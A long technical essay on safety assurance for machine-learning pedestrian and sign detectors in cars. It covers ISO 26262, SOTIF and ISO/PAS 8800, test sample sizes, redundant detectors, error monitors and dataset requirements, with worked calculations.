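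The largest of these networks has 240 neurons, compared with more than 82,000 in the version of Nvidia's steering network that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested. Faster computers may narrow that difference. The proof also relied on the motion predictor being a separate unit that takes the position of the vehicle on the left as an input variable. The steering network receives only pixels, so the grounding problem is an obstacle to such a proof.

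## Error rates, redundancy and runtime monitors

Without a formal proof, the developers of an image-based detector have to count its errors on test images, and they will always find some. Part 6 of ISO 26262 gives them no way to argue that the number is low enough.

### Why every failed test counts

In ISO 26262, software errors are systematic, meaning they have a cause in the design or code and recur whenever the same input does. Under the standard, programmers should therefore fix every known error, although a low rate of random hardware failures is acceptable. Programmers may still overlook errors on inputs they have not considered, which the standard addresses through rigorous test case selection and coverage.

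Under clause 9.4.3, unit tests must demonstrate that a unit has its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that, at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and developers must assess it carefully. If a detector misses 4 per cent of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, its developers have 400 failures to assess.

Developers also cannot fix these failures one by one. They can add the 400 images to the training set and retrain, but they can no longer use those images to test how the network handles new ones. The retrained network may also miss people the old one detected, and it will again fail on some images in a new test set.

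A released network gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its misses are systematic in ISO's sense. But nobody can predict which images it will encounter on the road, and over many pedestrians the misses occur at a rate, much like random hardware failures. This is why participants in the Swedish workshops asked whether the rules for systematic faults or those for random hardware failures apply.

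### Rigour, a target rate or the architecture

Salay and Czarnecki keep ISO 26262's argument from rigour, and their new requirements are meant to make it work for learned components. But rigour is only an indirect sign of a low error rate, and in 2018 there was little experience to show that a team that met all the new requirements would produce a detector that missed few enough people.

In the same report, Salay and Czarnecki also call for a limit on the error rate, which they say follows from the safety requirements and their ASIL. Testing should bring the rate below this limit for the examples the team has and for those it can derive from them. They give no number for any ASIL. Henriksson and colleagues, who also wanted numerical requirements, found it still unclear how a company should set them under SOTIF. A company cannot derive the number from the ASIL alone, because two functions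 at ASIL D may encounter very different numbers of pedestrians per hour.

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that at a high ASIL, more or better training data are unlikely ever to make the error rate low enough. Their reason was the "curse of dimensionality", the same growth in combinations that makes input partitioning so laborious. They wanted the standard to require fault tolerance, so that the rest of the system can handle failures of the learned component. The 2018 report combines this with the other two positions, since the architecture has to compensate for any error rate still above the limit after testing, and a company needs the limit to know how much compensation is required.

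### Three million pedestrians

Suppose the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. Let *p* be the true miss rate, and suppose the detector finds all *n* pedestrians in a test. If the pedestrians are independent samples of those on the road, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence, a detector with a miss rate at the limit must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

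(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

| Miss rate to rule out | Pedestrians needed if the detector misses none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If the detector misses one person in the last test, the team needs about 4.7 million pedestrians instead of three million.

Successive images of the same person are not independent, so the team has to count people rather than images. A camera recording 30 images a second collects three million images in 28 hours, but a test car that passes 100 different pedestrians an hour would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years of driving day and night, to pass three million people.

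The labels also have to be more accurate than the detector. If one in every 10,000 labels marks a person who isn't there, even a perfect detector will appear to miss about 300 people in the test, and somebody has to check each case.

The result is an average over all pedestrians. If one in 500 uses a wheelchair, the three million include about 6,000 wheelchair users. Detecting all of them rules out only miss rates above one in 2,000 for this group, a limit 500 times higher than the overall one. The team can reuse the images after retraining, but the more often it uses them to choose between versions, the less reliably the results predict performance on new images.

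### How far a test result reaches

The calculation covers only the luck of the draw. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined everything else that has to be true before a test result supports a safety case. They start from a contract for the learned component. Let *A* be the assumptions about the input, *M* the trained model, *G* the guarantee that its output must meet and ρ the probability that it does. The claim is:

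for all inputs *i* that satisfy *A*: ρ(*G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))) > required performance

Nobody can measure this probability over all inputs. Testers take a sample *s*, calculate a score *E*(*s*) and compare it with a target. The safety case then needs the following implication:

*E*(*s*) > target ⇒ ρ(*G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))) > required performance

Burton and colleagues break the justification for this step into four claims and assess how well an ordinary test set supports each one.

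| Claim | Assessment for a test set |
|---|---|
| The sample can reveal the relevant faults | The overall score can hide a specific systematic weakness |
| The sample represents the inputs in use | It probably shares the biases of the training data, and may lack rare critical cases even if it matches the road |
| The score is related to the required performance | Failures on realistic images do indicate weaknesses, but the car's equipment may differ from the equipment that recorded the images |
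| The result extends to all inputs | The size and make-up of the data set limit what the team can claim |

They illustrated the hidden weakness with partly concealed pedestrians. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a set of labelled street scenes, and looked for feature maps (the intermediate images that a layer computes) that responded to people's legs. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. In ten selected feature maps, the lower body caused activation in 80 to 85 per cent of cases when visible and in 5 to 25 per cent when masked. A test-set score would not have shown this dependence on the lower body.

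The experiment does not show how many people the network would miss for this reason. In the masked street scene shown in the paper, the network still detected the woman but also reported a road sign as a person. Burton and colleagues applied the same four claims to a method that searches exhaustively for harmful small changes to an image, and found that its results depend heavily on the starting images. They concluded that existing methods gave evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case and that companies would have to combine several. Their framework shows where an argument is weak, but it does not establish how much confidence four partly supported claims provide together.

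### Architectural patterns for the detector

Part 6 lists six methods for detecting errors in the software architecture and four for handling them. Salay and Czarnecki judged that these methods generally work as well for learned components as for programmed ones, and described several patterns for implementing them. The table shows five of these patterns applied to the pedestrian detector.

| Pattern | Use for the pedestrian detector | ISO 26262 methods |
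|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several types of model, trained on the same data, vote on each object | Diverse software design, independent parallel redundancy |
| Safety envelope | A programmed detector finds all objects while the learned one picks out people | Independent parallel redundancy |
| Simplex architecture | If the network has low confidence, a rule treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian | Graceful degradation |
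| Runtime verification with fail-safe | A monitor compares the output with the partial specification and switches the function off if they conflict | Plausibility check, external monitoring, graceful degradation |
| Gated classifier | Programmed rules decide the cases they cover and pass the rest to the network | None named |

Salay and Czarnecki give the safety envelope the most ambitious target, a zero error rate, because only the programmed part performs the safety function. The network can then make driving smoother, for instance by predicting where a person will walk, without its errors violating the safety requirement. But the pattern relies on the stricter requirement to detect all obstacles, so the error rate is zero only if the lidar and radar detect every one.

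The simplex architecture comes from control engineering, where a simple controller takes over when a complex one gets into difficulty. Applying the 8-foot rule to every object on the road would be impractical, because it would classify litter bins as pedestrians, but a car can use it for the few objects the network detects with low confidence. If the network misses a person altogether, it may produce no detection, and so no low confidence score to trigger the fallback.

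Runtime verification is similarly limited when the only usable condition is a height limit, which can expose false detections but not missed ones. The response to an alarm also depends on whether the car has a driver. An assisted car's system can switch itself off and warn the driver, but a driverless car that loses its detector at 50 km/h needs some other form of perception to stop somewhere safe.

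The gated classifier applies programmed rules first, and the developers can train the network only on the cases that the rules leave open. The rules resemble a plausibility check, but they replace the network's answer instead of checking it. Each object therefore gets an answer from only one of the two parts, so neither can correct the other.

### Misses that two detectors share

An ensemble could reduce the number of test samples needed if its detectors fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, independently of each other, and the car brakes if either reports a person. Both would miss the same person once in a million cases (0.001 × 0.001). The team could then test each detector on about 3,000 pedestrians instead of testing the pair on three million.

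But some scenes defeat both detectors, for example because the sun shines into the camera that they both use. Let *s* be the share of each detector's misses that come from such scenes, and let the other misses be independent. The joint miss rate is *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)<sup>2</sup>, which gives the following values for *p* = 0.001:

| Share of misses in common | Joint miss rate | Improvement over one detector |
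|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

If the two detectors share a tenth of their misses, both miss at once 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. A third detector that fails in the same scenes would hardly help, because shared misses already account for almost all of the joint miss rate.

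Developers can make shared misses rarer by diversifying the learned components. Salay and Czarnecki name two ways to do this, varying the type of model and varying the training data. Their own example of an ensemble varies only the type of model. All its models learn from the same images and share any gaps in them, a weakness that exida's engineers listed for their two lane-keeping networks. Even separate training sets do not help against low sun, for which the car needs a different kind of sensor.

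Salay and colleagues also suggested using redundant detectors to reveal errors, because a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. When the detectors all miss the same object, they don't disagree, so this check fails in the same scenes as the ensemble.

A fairly small test can show that two detectors do not fail independently. On 100,000 pedestrians, each detector would miss about 100. If a tenth of those misses are shared, both detectors will miss the same ten or so people, whereas independent detectors would most likely share no misses. Confirming that the pair misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million still takes a test on three million, unless the team has another reason to believe that the detectors fail independently.

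Redundancy also affects false alarms. If two detectors each report a person in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, independently of each other, a car that brakes for either report brakes wrongly about twice as often as with one detector. If the car brakes only when both report a person, the false alarms nearly disappear but the misses roughly double.

### Monitors that look for errors

A monitor that recognises when the detector is likely to be wrong could reduce the miss rate without a second detector. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, review such monitors. They work at Texas A&M University and the chip company Nvidia, and consider inherently safe machine learning to be far off. They therefore concentrate on making models more robust and on making systems fail safely. Monitors for ordinary software follow rules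 that detect a crash, a passing hardware error or a car leaving its permitted conditions. No such rule describes a missed pedestrian, so researchers have developed three kinds of error detector:

- **Uncertainty estimation** measures how unsure the network is, for example by running it many times with some of its units switched off at random and comparing the answers. One implementation for a steering network needed 128 runs per image. At 30 images a second, that is 3,840 runs every second.
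- **In-distribution error detectors** look for mistakes on familiar kinds of input. The network may decline to answer when its confidence is low, which reduces errors but leaves more cases unanswered. Mohseni and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the errors of the first.
- **Out-of-distribution detectors** look for inputs unlike the training data, such as an unknown road sign. The network's own confidence is a poor guide to such inputs, so one remedy is to train additional "reject" outputs on unlabelled images of other things.

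The review shows which techniques were available but reports no detection rates, so readers can't tell whether any of them was good enough for a car. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a monitor would have to catch 99.9 per cent of those misses, in time for the car to react, to reduce the miss rate to one in a million.

Henriksson and colleagues tested three out-of-distribution monitors on four networks that sort small images into ten classes. When set to catch 95 per cent of the images from an unfamiliar collection of photographs, the monitors also rejected between 46 and 72 per cent of the familiar images. This test is unusually hard because the familiar and unfamiliar collections share some classes. The monitors generally did better when the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers, but the results were unstable. A common measure of how well a monitor separates familiar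 from unfamiliar images varied by up to 20 points between versions of the networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A team that retrains its detector would therefore have to evaluate the monitor again.

An unfamiliar image is also an imperfect sign that a detector has missed someone, because a detector may handle a strange scene well and overlook somebody in an ordinary one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this on everyday photographs in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. Their detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. They then used monitors to filter out doubtful images, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and recalculated the share for the images that remained. It rose to only about 65 per cent with three conventional out-of-distribution monitors, but to 84.5 per cent with a monitor trained on the detector's own failures.

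This monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision network. On six collections of images in other styles, the average share of people found was only 34.2 per cent, but most of these were cartoons, paintings and similar images, which matter little for a car. On images of bad weather, the share reached 71.4 per cent, about three points more than with the best of the three conventional monitors. A car would still have to respond sensibly to the images that the monitor rejects.

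The evidence closest to driving concerns lidar. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a detector on recorded drives by summarising its internal signals over several successive frames. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. This was the case in about 15 per cent of the test frames. The table shows what the best version of the monitor would do with 1,000 such frames, of which about 153 contain a miss:

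| Share of error frames caught | Error frames caught | False alarms among the 847 good frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | About 200 |
| 90% | 137 | About 540 |
| 95% | 145 | About 640 |

At the 99 per cent setting, every version of the monitor gave false alarms on more than 90 per cent of good frames, so a driverless car that slowed down for each alarm would make little progress. Using several frames instead of one reduced false alarms at the 95 per cent setting only from 82 to 76 per cent of good frames. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance as a warning sign, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, some of which the detector recognises with high confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation and do not claim that it can assure safety by itself.

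## What later standards did with specification, insufficiency and data

ISO's list of main changes for the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not mention machine learning, so most of the early proposals had to wait for later documents. A proposal could meet one of three fates:

- **Taken up:** a later standard contains it in substance, even if the wording differs.
- **Changed:** a later standard deals with the same problem in a different form.
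- **Dropped:** no later standard contains it, or one contradicts it.

The hardest conclusion to support is that a later standard dropped a subject, while the full texts are available only for purchase. A contents list can show that a subject has its own clause, but a subject without one may still be mentioned in the text.

### Influence or parallel discovery

A standards committee can arrive at the same proposal as an earlier paper without having read the paper. For example, anyone who specifies what a training set must contain will eventually want to check the images against that specification. Evidence that a paper influenced a standard can come from people who worked on both, citations, and wording that the two are unlikely to share by chance.

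Simon Burton is the clearest personal link between the early papers and the later standards. He co-wrote the 2017 safety case for a learned object detector and several of the papers that followed. A profile on AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, describes him as convenor of ISO's working group on safety and AI for road vehicles and leader of the development of ISO/PAS 8800, though this third-party claim deserves some caution. Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote the 2020 data requirements for the pedestrian crossing, belongs to the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO subcommittee, according to Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI.

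It is harder to check whether ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) cites the early papers. Its bibliography begins on page 167, beyond the free preview, so only buyers can see it.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 tells developers to derive test cases with the same four methods that Salay and Czarnecki had applied to data sets in 2018. Both lists come from Part 6 of ISO 26262, so the match does not show that their work influenced the standard. The standard's vocabulary of causes is a closer match to a later paper. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 proposes a "causal model" of functional insufficiencies, and one of its headings is "Categories of evidence". *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) also proposes such a model and sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories. But ISO (2021) had already presented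 the project to a United Nations working group on vehicle rules, so ideas may have passed from the committee to the paper as well as from the paper to the committee.

### Four documents on overlapping subjects

| Document | Date | Scope | Part on machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 4804 | 2020 | Automated driving | An annex |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, at all levels of automation | Annex D.2 |
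| ISO/TS 5083, successor to ISO/TR 4804 | Still a draft in December 2024 | Developing and validating automated vehicles, mainly at levels 3 and 4, including cybersecurity | Annex B |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds | The whole document |

Annexes on machine learning preceded ISO/PAS 8800. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the title of Annex D.2 as "Implications for Machine Learning". BSI published the original proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 for comment as *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The new document was to address gaps in ISO 26262 concerning AI components and harmonise what the annexes of ISO 21448 and ISO/TR 4804 already contained. Annex B of the published ISO/TS 5083 now applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

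ISO/PAS 8800 covers more functions than ISO 21448 (SOTIF), which applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. An engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance, for example, falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk are not possible, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document instead concentrates on principles for a project's own assurance argument. In this respect it is closer to the 2017 safety case than to the rewritten clauses that Salay and Czarnecki wanted in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

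The specification is still in force, but ISO's catalogue lists it as "to be revised" (stage 90.92). The Serbian standards institute's copy of the ISO project record dates that stage to 10 February 2026 and lists two successor projects, for a Part 1 and a Part 2, both marked as abandoned. The second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was to contain general requirements and had the same scope as the existing document. It ended on 16 March 2026. In June the working group began a technical report instead of a new part, which the German standards body, DIN, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. That report cannot replace the specification, which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw by December 2030 under the six-year rule.

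### Specification

ISO 21448:2022 recognises the specification gap as a cause of harm. It defines a functional insufficiency as either an "insufficiency of specification" or a "performance insufficiency", as quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) illustrates the term with a vehicle-level example, in which developers may have specified too little braking for a particular scenario, and a component-level example, in which they may have chosen a detection range too short for the roads the car will drive on.

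In the 2018 assessment of Part 6, an incomplete specification kept a learned component from complying. Under ISO 21448, it is a weakness that developers must look for, assess and reduce until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen object that the standard still assumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before release. For the pedestrian detector, developers would have to identify wheelchair users and people under umbrellas before the car encounters them on the road.

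Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 then deals with the component itself. As Hawkins restates it, the objective is a "complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements" that is sufficient to ensure safety. The word "complete" describes the set of requirements here, and nobody has to fix the right output for every input. Developers must also:

- define the input space, meaning the range of inputs the system has to handle, in enough detail to begin the work;
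- trace each refined requirement either to a safety requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency;
- justify that the refined requirements are reasonable for meeting the original safety requirements or for preventing or mitigating insufficiencies;
- report to the developers of the surrounding system wherever the component meets its requirements for only part of the input space.

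The tracing rule restores some of the traceability that Spanfelner and colleagues found broken in 2012. Under the reporting rule, a partial failure is a normal result that the rest of the car must handle.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm derive nine requirements for a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. They start from a single statement that the system must use diverse sensing to keep the car within its permitted area. The learned part must classify the car's position correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, lose less than 1 per cent accuracy when satellite positioning drifts by 5 metres, and vary by at most 2 per cent between types of area. If the confidence score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe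 state within 100 milliseconds.

Most of the rules that allow no errors cover how the system responds to a bad score, a failed sensor or an old map, and ordinary software can carry them out. The requirements on the model are mainly rates, so Salay and Czarnecki's partial specification, which constrained every output, has become a limit on how often the component may err.

The numbers also need checking against each other. The requirement for 99 per cent accuracy also allows at most one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies the position five times a second, the rate at which it computes its confidence, it makes 180,000 classifications in that time. An accuracy of 99 per cent would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, which is 1,800 times the stated limit. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept, but it shows that a requirement can be fully traceable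 to its source and still be inconsistent.

### From insufficiency to failure

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton equated functional insufficiency with performance limitation in 2018, but the 2022 definition does not. The definition also covers programmed components. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), for example, applies it to a component that plans the car's path.

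In the case of the missed wheelchair user, the missing requirement now counts as a specification insufficiency and the shortage of examples as a performance insufficiency. The definition does not settle how to classify the mislabelled images, because that still depends on whether the training data count as part of the specification.

The causal model that Burton published in 2022 provides the steps between such a weakness and an accident. He based it on the familiar chain of fault, error and failure:

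1. A limitation of the training data or the model's architecture causes an insufficiency in the trained model.
2. An input that acts as a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output.
3. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, fails to compensate for the wrong output.
4. The learned system as a whole causes an unsafe action, which is the safety-related failure.

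Sämann and colleagues had described much the same chain in 2020. Burton adds the post-processing step, so developers can tell whether a measure prevents the insufficiency or only stops its consequences. He treats faults in the computer that runs the model as a separate but similar chain, covered by ISO 26262.

Burton also connects the chain to the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448. He reuses the contract of 2019, with assumptions *A*, guarantee *G* and learned system *M*, and adds *P*(*i*), the probability of meeting input *i* on the road. The system is acceptably safe if

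Σ<sub>*A*(*i*) and *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))</sub> *P*(*i*) / Σ<sub>*A*(*i*)</sub> *P*(*i*) ≥ *AC*

where *AC* is the minimum acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantee. Since nobody knows *P* exactly, Burton replaces the left side with 1 − λ, where λ is the share of tested inputs on which the system breaks its guarantee.

The substitution can change whether a system passes. If a team tests 5,000 day images with 5 failures and 5,000 night images with 40, λ is 0.0045 and the system does not meet an *AC* of 0.998. But if only a tenth of driving takes place at night, the probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.0017, and the system passes. Burton therefore recommends choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution on the road. He and two colleagues had not required this of validation data in 2018.

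Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 contains the later form of the chain. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes its central step, in which a triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, resulting in an AI error". The error can then spread through the AI system. Faults and insufficiencies occupy the same place in this chain, so the disagreement about the mislabelled images matters less than it did in 2020. Investigators must look for what activated the weakness and where the error spread, whichever term they use. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, since ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies.

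According to Priyadershi and colleagues, Clause 13 makes the chain binding by requiring safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in it. They read "cause" strictly, as something that, if changed, would change the result. On this reading, if the detector often misses wheelchair users and the training set contains few of them, developers would have to add images of them, retrain and see whether the misses fall before calling the shortage a cause. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an interpretive choice and that a looser reading would demand less.

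Czarnecki and Kuwajima found the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448 too coarse for perception because it does not represent errors over time. At 50 km/h a car travels less than half a metre between images from a camera that takes 30 a second, so a single missed detection is usually harmless. During 60 misses in a row, the car travels about 28 metres. They propose specifying hazardous patterns of errors, for example by limiting the total time a detector may lose an obstacle during an approach.

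In the 2018 assessment, Krzysztof Czarnecki expected little help from SOTIF. Five years later, he and Kuwajima called SOTIF a promising framework and judged that ISO 26262 still did not adequately cover the insufficiencies of AI components.

### Data requirements compared

In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki proposed six clauses on data and training. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers a whole dataset life cycle, from requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance, with a safety analysis alongside. This comparison relies on Hawkins's restatement of the requirements and on ISO's headings.

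| Proposal of 2018 | Counterpart in ISO/PAS 8800 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1: write a data set specification beside the partial specification | A dataset requirements specification that traces to the AI safety requirements | Taken up, with a different partner document |
| MLDS1: collect a data set | Gathering and creating data are required activities | Taken up |
| MLDS2: verify the data against its specification | Dataset verification, followed by a separate validation | Taken up and extended |
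| MLDS3: quantify the uncertainty in the data | A safety analysis of dataset insufficiencies and their root causes; uncertainty has its own heading in Clause 9 | Changed |
| MLTR1: analyse training for drift, overfitting and safety in the loss function | Iterative updates after problems in use, and dataset maintenance; Clause 15 has a heading on training principles | Changed; the public headings do not show what became of the loss function |
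| MLVT1: specify how to divide the data | Separate training and validation sets; no rule for the division in the restated requirements | Uncertain |

The largest addition is a safety analysis in which developers must identify possible defects in the data and their causes, determine whether those defects could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures. Salay and Czarnecki had required a check against a specification, which cannot reveal omissions in the specification itself, such as a failure to include wheelchairs.

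ISO also separates completeness from representativeness, which the 2018 phrase "adequately representative" had combined. Priyadershi and colleagues cite them as distinct properties in Clause 11. A team can therefore record that its images include enough running children and, separately, that the proportion of running children in them differs from the proportion on the road.

Drift gets more attention than in the 2020 requirements for the pedestrian crossing. Maintenance is now a separate phase, and the life cycle must account for insufficiencies that appear after deployment. The "data harvesting" of 2018 is now routine in industry. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers flag wrong predictions from cars in use, relabel the images, retrain the network and deploy it again. The paper treats existing standards as high-level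 guidance and proposes measurable indicators for each property of a dataset. Each company thus still decides how many images are enough.

These similarities show that the 2018 proposals were sound, but they are weak evidence that the proposals influenced the later standards. The sequence of specifying, collecting and verifying follows the V model, which members of automotive safety committees already know.

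### Hazards without a malfunction

In 2017, Salay and colleagues asked for a definition of hazard that did not depend on a malfunction. ISO made that change in ISO 21448:2022 but not in ISO 26262:2018. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 refers to "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", while ISO 26262 kept "malfunctioning behavior" in its definition.

The new definition covers only part of the 2017 concern. It still ties harm to what the vehicle does, so a driver's gradual loss of skill fits poorly. Koopman and Widen see a similar limit with driverless cars. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. A car that stops because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but still delay an ambulance, which is not the kind of loss the definitions mainly cover.

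A hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues shows what the wider definition adds. A car is on a road near a motorway. The system wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. Under ISO 26262 they rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM, the class below ASIL A, where ordinary quality control is enough. Under ISO 21448 the developers must still assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above the lowest classes.

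ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083. This divides the work without dropping the proposal, but the developers of a learned component then depend on others to find the hazard and allocate a safety requirement to them.

### What a developer now has to write

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that recognises stop signs, and leaves hardware failures and ordinary software faults to a separate argument. Each phase produces work products, which then serve as evidence in the assurance argument:

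| Phase | Work products |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Input space definition; AI safety requirements; known insufficiencies and the inputs they affect |
| Design | Architecture; development process; the implemented component |
| Data | Life cycle definition; evidence from its phases; evidence from the safety analyses; dataset requirements specification |
| Verification and validation | Verification report; integrated system; validation report |

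The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins derives three safety requirements from this limit, the frame rate and the braking distance. The network must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, keep false detections below about 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins gives numbers where the 2017 safety case used letters as placeholders, but does not print the calculation behind them. At 30 frames a second, a 1 per cent rate would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that processes the network's output has to combine several frames.

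He then translates the three requirements into one measure that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises how many signs a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct, and the best score is 1. Hawkins notes that the developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements. This justification matters because a detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90 but still fail the requirement for 95 per cent.

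The second requirement on the model applies the same score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, concealment and damage to the sign. The five data requirements follow the headings of the 2020 pedestrian crossing example: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Hawkins worked on both, so this is clearly inheritance, but it concerns his example and not the text of the standard.

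The completeness requirement calls for samples of each viable combination of conditions. The conditions form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and pairing each with the data set's 43 classes of sign makes 74,304 pairs. The set contains about 52,000 images, so if every combination were viable, it could not include even one image for each pair. Hawkins reports a shortage only for heavy rain, and fills the gaps with synthetic images.

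The team also departs from other requirements because of the data available. The car will drive in the UK, but the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not apply. One requirement calls for equal numbers of images for every sign in the British regulations, but the team merges rare wildlife warnings into a single class. This balances the data set but does not meet the requirement as written. Under the iterative process of ISO/PAS 8800, the developers should then amend the requirement and record why.

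People who did not develop the model assemble a separate data set for the final tests, with extra images of extreme conditions. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale of artificial disturbance. If fog on the road can be thicker than that, the developers have to report the limit to the vehicle team, which may restrict the system to lighter fog.

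## What later standards did with method tables, interpretability and limits on learning

Salay and Czarnecki wrote their 2018 proposals as amendments to Part 6 of ISO 26262, but ISO has not yet amended Part 6 for machine learning. The second edition appeared four months after their report and kept the method tables. ISO reviewed and confirmed that edition in 2024, so the tables, which were written for programmed software, are still current.

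### The next edition of ISO 26262

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a preview by a testing and certification company, lists three changes for machine learning. The committee would tailor how Part 6 is applied, extend an annex on configuration and add guidelines for handling training data. These changes would come close to what the Canadian group asked for in 2017.

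The text is still far from final. According to the Serbian standards institute, ISS, comments on a second working draft of Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026. In July 2026, Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift, among the gaps the committees had to address. Part 6 had drawn the most comments, about 300. The expected publication date has also slipped. UL's preview gave 2027, HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2027, and Omnex gave the second quarter of 2028.

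Automotive SPICE, the process model to which Falcini and Lami had mapped their learning life cycle, changed sooner. Its version 4.0 of November 2023 added processes for machine learning, according to Omnex.

### Annex C and the count of 2017

The closest successor to the 2017 count is Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML". The seven-page annex is informative, so a company can claim conformity without following it. The free preview shows the annex's title but not its findings, so only buyers can check whether ISO's result is close to 40 per cent.

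Other passages show how ISO treated some of the same methods. Hawkins restates the requirements of Clause 12 on verification. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025) lists seven traditional techniques that do not directly apply to typical AI models. The list is her own and does not reproduce Annex C. She is an assessor at exida, whose engineers mapped the work products of ISO 26262 in 2019.

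| Method in Part 6 | Salay and Czarnecki, 2018 | ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 | O'Brien, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests derived from requirements | Apply within the partial specification | Kept, as statistical tests | Not on her list |
| Equivalence classes, boundary values, error guessing | Apply as far as the partial specification reaches | Kept | Not on her list |
| Unit tests | Apply in general | Tests of AI components required | Not directly applicable |
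| Static code analysis | Applies with tools that check the model's properties | No heading of its own | Not directly applicable |
| Statement and branch coverage | Does not apply directly, but similar measures exist | No heading of its own | Not directly applicable |

The methods ISO kept are those that need only inputs and outputs, which agrees with the early assessments. The disagreement about unit tests is mostly about what counts as a unit. The Canadian group treated a whole trained model as one unit, and testers can easily give it images. O'Brien appears to mean the building blocks inside the model, and nobody has specified what a single layer should output.

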